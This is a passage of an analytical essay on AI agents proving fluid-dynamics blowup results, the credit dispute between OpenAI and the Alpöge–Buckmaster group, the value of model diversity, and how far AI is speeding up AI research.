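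The successful method also had human origins. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. After 2013, most specialists simulated a blowup on a computer and then proved that the errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 thesis, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer, which made the pair unusual in their field. They add small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate, as Terence Tao (2026) explains. They then keep adding smaller ripples without end. By 2023 they had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, and the prize required a smooth one.

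According to Scientific American, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the company's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, but said its Euler proof used totally different means. OpenAI's Euler proof also amplifies a localized oscillation and repeats the construction, so the two methods may have more in common than Bubeck suggested. Either way, the agents finished a line of work that two people had continued while it was unfashionable. To find new methods of building AI, agents would also need to start such lines of work.

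### What a rival group repeated and added

Buckmaster had been working on the same family of problems for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival lab. They describe this as a personal collaboration, and they used both Claude and OpenAI's models. On 15 August they proved that an Euler flow can blow up under a smooth external force. They published the proof on 7 September, hours before OpenAI announced its own results. In November they published two more proofs, one of them with the mathematician Matei Coiculescu.

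| Result | Who proved it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup, smooth outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, August | New |
| Euler blowup, no outside force | OpenAI's agents, September | New, and stronger |
| Navier–Stokes blowup, smooth outside force | OpenAI's agents, September | New |
| Euler blowup, no outside force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November | Repeated OpenAI's result in a proof that people can read |
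| Navier–Stokes blowup, no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November | New, and stronger than OpenAI's |

The last result shows that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which OpenAI's proof had left open. This was the question most specialists had in mind. According to Scientific American, they usually leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed it made no difference to whether a blowup could occur. Because a force of zero is smooth, the November proof also establishes version C, and it shows that version A is false. The groups that OpenAI had assigned to A were therefore trying to prove a false statement, but assigning them to it was a reasonable hedge when nobody knew the answer.

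The two Navier–Stokes proofs also took different routes. In November the pair used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This was one of the routes specialists had expected to work. OpenAI might have tried it next, but had less reason to continue after settling the prize question.

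Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis, a prize problem about how prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI's agents had worked on every open prize problem until staff moved them all to Navier–Stokes. Eleven weeks later, Alpöge had proved a more general form of the hypothesis with an internal AI model. This is a good example of one organisation finishing what another had set aside, although models were improving so quickly that OpenAI might also have solved it in November.

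The dispute over credit makes it harder to say what OpenAI did independently. Buckmaster writes that almost nobody else he knew was trying to use a smooth outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't arrive at that approach in a few days. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer, though he says he is accusing nobody. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months couldn't have influenced the model.

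Even on OpenAI's account, a rival affected the timing. A rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a prize problem persuaded OpenAI to try, although they had solved a related problem instead. A sole program would hear no such rumours about competitors, but it might need them less because its director would know what every team had achieved.

Rivalry also had drawbacks. Buckmaster wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but published early under pressure and called his own Euler paper "AI slop". When he contacted OpenAI on 3 September, a mathematician there asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power. They didn't speak until 6 September, after OpenAI had its proof. A single program could have combined the pair's August method with OpenAI's stronger model a week earlier. That would have saved a few days and perhaps a few million dollars, which is very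 little compared with the value of a result nobody else had.

Lost trust may do more lasting harm. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Axios asks whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who distrusts one lab can now use another's model. If one program owned the only strong models, outsiders would have to show it their drafts or work without those models, and some would probably keep their best ideas to themselves.

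### Copies of one model

One lab's agents may not be able to replace rival labs, because 10,000 copies of a model could all get stuck in the same places. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that major discoveries are more likely to come from teams of different AIs than from one extremely capable system. It cites a mathematical result that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual solvers on a hard enough problem, because when one member gets stuck, another can carry on.

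Variety also stops a group from settling on one answer too early. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking, and by 1984 they had strong evidence that bacteria were the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest keeping groups of AI agents partly separate so that an early promising result doesn't draw them all to it. OpenAI's agents also worked in separate groups, but after a while its staff shared findings between them, which sped up the search for a proof and may also have ended some unusual attempts.

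A lab can make its agents differ in several ways, and Singer and Garzino Demo think some work better than others:

- It can make each copy's choice of words more random, so that copies wander into different parts of the problem.
- It can prompt copies to think like different specialists, for example an economist and a political theorist.
- It can train separate models on different data or with different network designs.

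The first two take little compute, but every copy has the same gaps in its training. A model asked to criticise its own answer will generally miss whatever it missed before. Separately trained models are less likely to make the same mistakes, but each one requires another training run.

An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem, unless the problem falls in its model's blind spot, in which case no copy can solve it. Each model has a 30 percent chance of such a blind spot. With n copies of one model, the chance of success is

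0.7 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The last column splits the same number of agents between two models whose blind spots are independent.

| Agents | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 91% |

With 100 agents, a second model adds almost nothing, because the lab is limited by the number of attempts it can make. With 10,000 agents, it is limited by the variety of those attempts, so a million more copies of the first model would still leave it at 70 percent. If the two models shared the same blind spots half the time, the figure for using both with 10,000 agents would fall to about 80 percent. That is closer to what one would expect from today's models, whose mistakes grow more alike as they improve.

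Singer and Garzino Demo rely on formal models and the history of science rather than experiments with AI teams, so the size of the benefit from diversity is uncertain. Some of their historical examples also suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a fair counterexample to any strong version of their argument, because the company used copies of one model, updated along the way, and they were varied enough to find the proof.

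Their argument doesn't clearly favour rival labs over a merger, either. One program could train several different models. A merged American program would inherit GPT, Claude and Gemini, and could put all three on the same problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge did something similar as ordinary customers of two labs. The risk is that a director trying to save compute might later question the need for three models that do much the same things.

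### When ideas are cheap

Mathematics suits AI agents unusually well because proofs are easy to check. A computer can reject a wrong proof written in Lean without anyone having to understand it. New ways of training a model can only be checked with slow test runs.

Progress in the two kinds of work has so far differed as expected. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that discovery had clearly sped up in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities. It found no comparable change in public records for algorithms, including contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible, even though AI contributed to some of the records in both contests. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model beat the best known results on all five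 optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. The note predates the September models, and public contests may reveal little about labs' private work.

When ideas are plentiful, a lab's progress depends on how many it can test and how well it chooses them. Suppose agents propose 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and the lab has enough chips to test 100. If it picks at random, it finds one good idea on average. Proposing 20,000 ideas of the same quality wouldn't help, but doubling the chips would raise the average to two. If somebody first screens the original 10,000 and keeps half of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad, 50 good ideas and 495 bad ones remain, so 100 tests find about nine good ones.

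In this example, decent judgement helps as much as having nine times as many chips, while a merger would give the leading lab only 3.5 times as many. If each lab uses its own AI agents to screen ideas, a merger that kept only one model would also leave the field with a single screen, so rejected ideas would get no second chance.

For now, people still make many of the research decisions. Axios reported that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a label that implies human supervision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work. AI was already writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google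 DeepMind attributed Argon's better-than-expected performance to more compute and organisational investment.

These findings are compatible, because code is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model. AI does 12 percent of that coding alone and halves the human time on the rest. Coding then takes 0.88 × 0.5 = 44 percent as long as before, and the whole project takes

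0.7 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 83 percent

as long, which makes it only 1.2 times as fast. A gain of that size would be easy to miss among all the other changes at a lab.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and the October report could not have covered the later ones, so both statements may be right. The incentives also differed, since a safety report is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up AI research, while a chief executive promoting new models benefits from saying that it is. Frequent releases are poor evidence of faster research,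 because a company can release several versions of much the same model.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. If agents increasingly decide which experiments get chips, their blind spots will affect both the ideas a lab comes up with and the ones it tests.
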